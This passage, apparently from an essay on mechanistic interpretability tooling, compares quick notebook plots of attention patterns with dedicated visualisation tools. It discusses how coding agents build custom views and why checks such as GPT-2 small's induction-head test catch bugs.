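A = torch.stack([cache[f"blocks.{l}.attn.hook_pattern"][0]
                 for l in range(12)])
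best = A[:, :, q, k].flatten().topk(5)
for w, i in zip(best.values, best.indices):
    print(f"layer {i // 12}, head {i % 12}: {w:.2f}")
```

Quick notebook plots are arguably sufficient, and elaborate tools premature. *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a short tutorial, shows how to get almost every activation a researcher is likely to want with a single command. A researcher can also change a notebook plot as soon as the question changes, while the design of a finished tool fixes in advance which questions are easy to ask. No study has shown that people find answers faster with more elaborate views, so it's hard to justify spending months building one.

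This argument is convincing for a short prompt in a small model. It is weaker for large models and long texts, where the patterns no longer fit in memory and someone has to solve the storage and access problems first. Convenience also matters more than the argument implies, because people who have to write code for every follow-up question will ask fewer of them. Luger and colleagues say two of their four heads would have been much harder to understand without the links to features and to other heads. They developed the tool, so this is weak evidence of its value to others, but the chain of steps in the Zambian example would be tedious to follow by hand.

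A reasonable compromise is to start in a notebook and build an interface only for plots that researchers have needed in several investigations. A ranking of heads for a pair of tokens and a lens grid with pinned words would both qualify, but the picture of Llama-2-7B's whole state probably wouldn't.

### Views that coding agents build on request

Coding agents make this choice less important because they can write a custom view in minutes. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that making an interpretability tool often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". Luger and colleagues rely on this for HeadVis, suggesting that users give its unfinished programs to Claude Code along with their model and dataset. Lin says he built interp-engine with AI assistance that he carefully directed and validated.

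The vLLM-Lens developers found that agents could add new hooks fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM's inner workings, which have little documentation. HeadVis suits agents well because its documentation specifies every file format exactly, and the interface won't work if the agent gets one wrong. If an agent takes the state entering a layer instead of the one leaving it, no such failure reveals the mistake. An agent could have made the same four mistakes as the Olmo author and produced a better-looking plot.

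When tools are easy to build, the existing ones also become hard to find. Lin and colleagues therefore started Interpretability Explorer, a public map of tools, papers and replications that anyone can contribute to. Searching it is worthwhile before asking an agent to build something, because others may already have found the errors in an existing tool.

Coding agents reduce the need for one large tool that does everything, but they make shared standards more valuable. Fixed names for hook points make an agent less likely to confuse two layers, and it can check its code against published lenses and test values. In *MechInterp-Replication*, a project that Lin and colleagues describe, a coding agent repeats a published experiment on another model and submits the outcome for review. These results could give agents more to check their work against.

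A newcomer who asks an agent to build a view should ask for the checks in the same request and personally run at least one on a case with a known answer. For an attention tool, the test with repeated random tokens is enough. If head 5 of layer 5 in GPT-2 small doesn't show its induction stripe, the tool has a bug.
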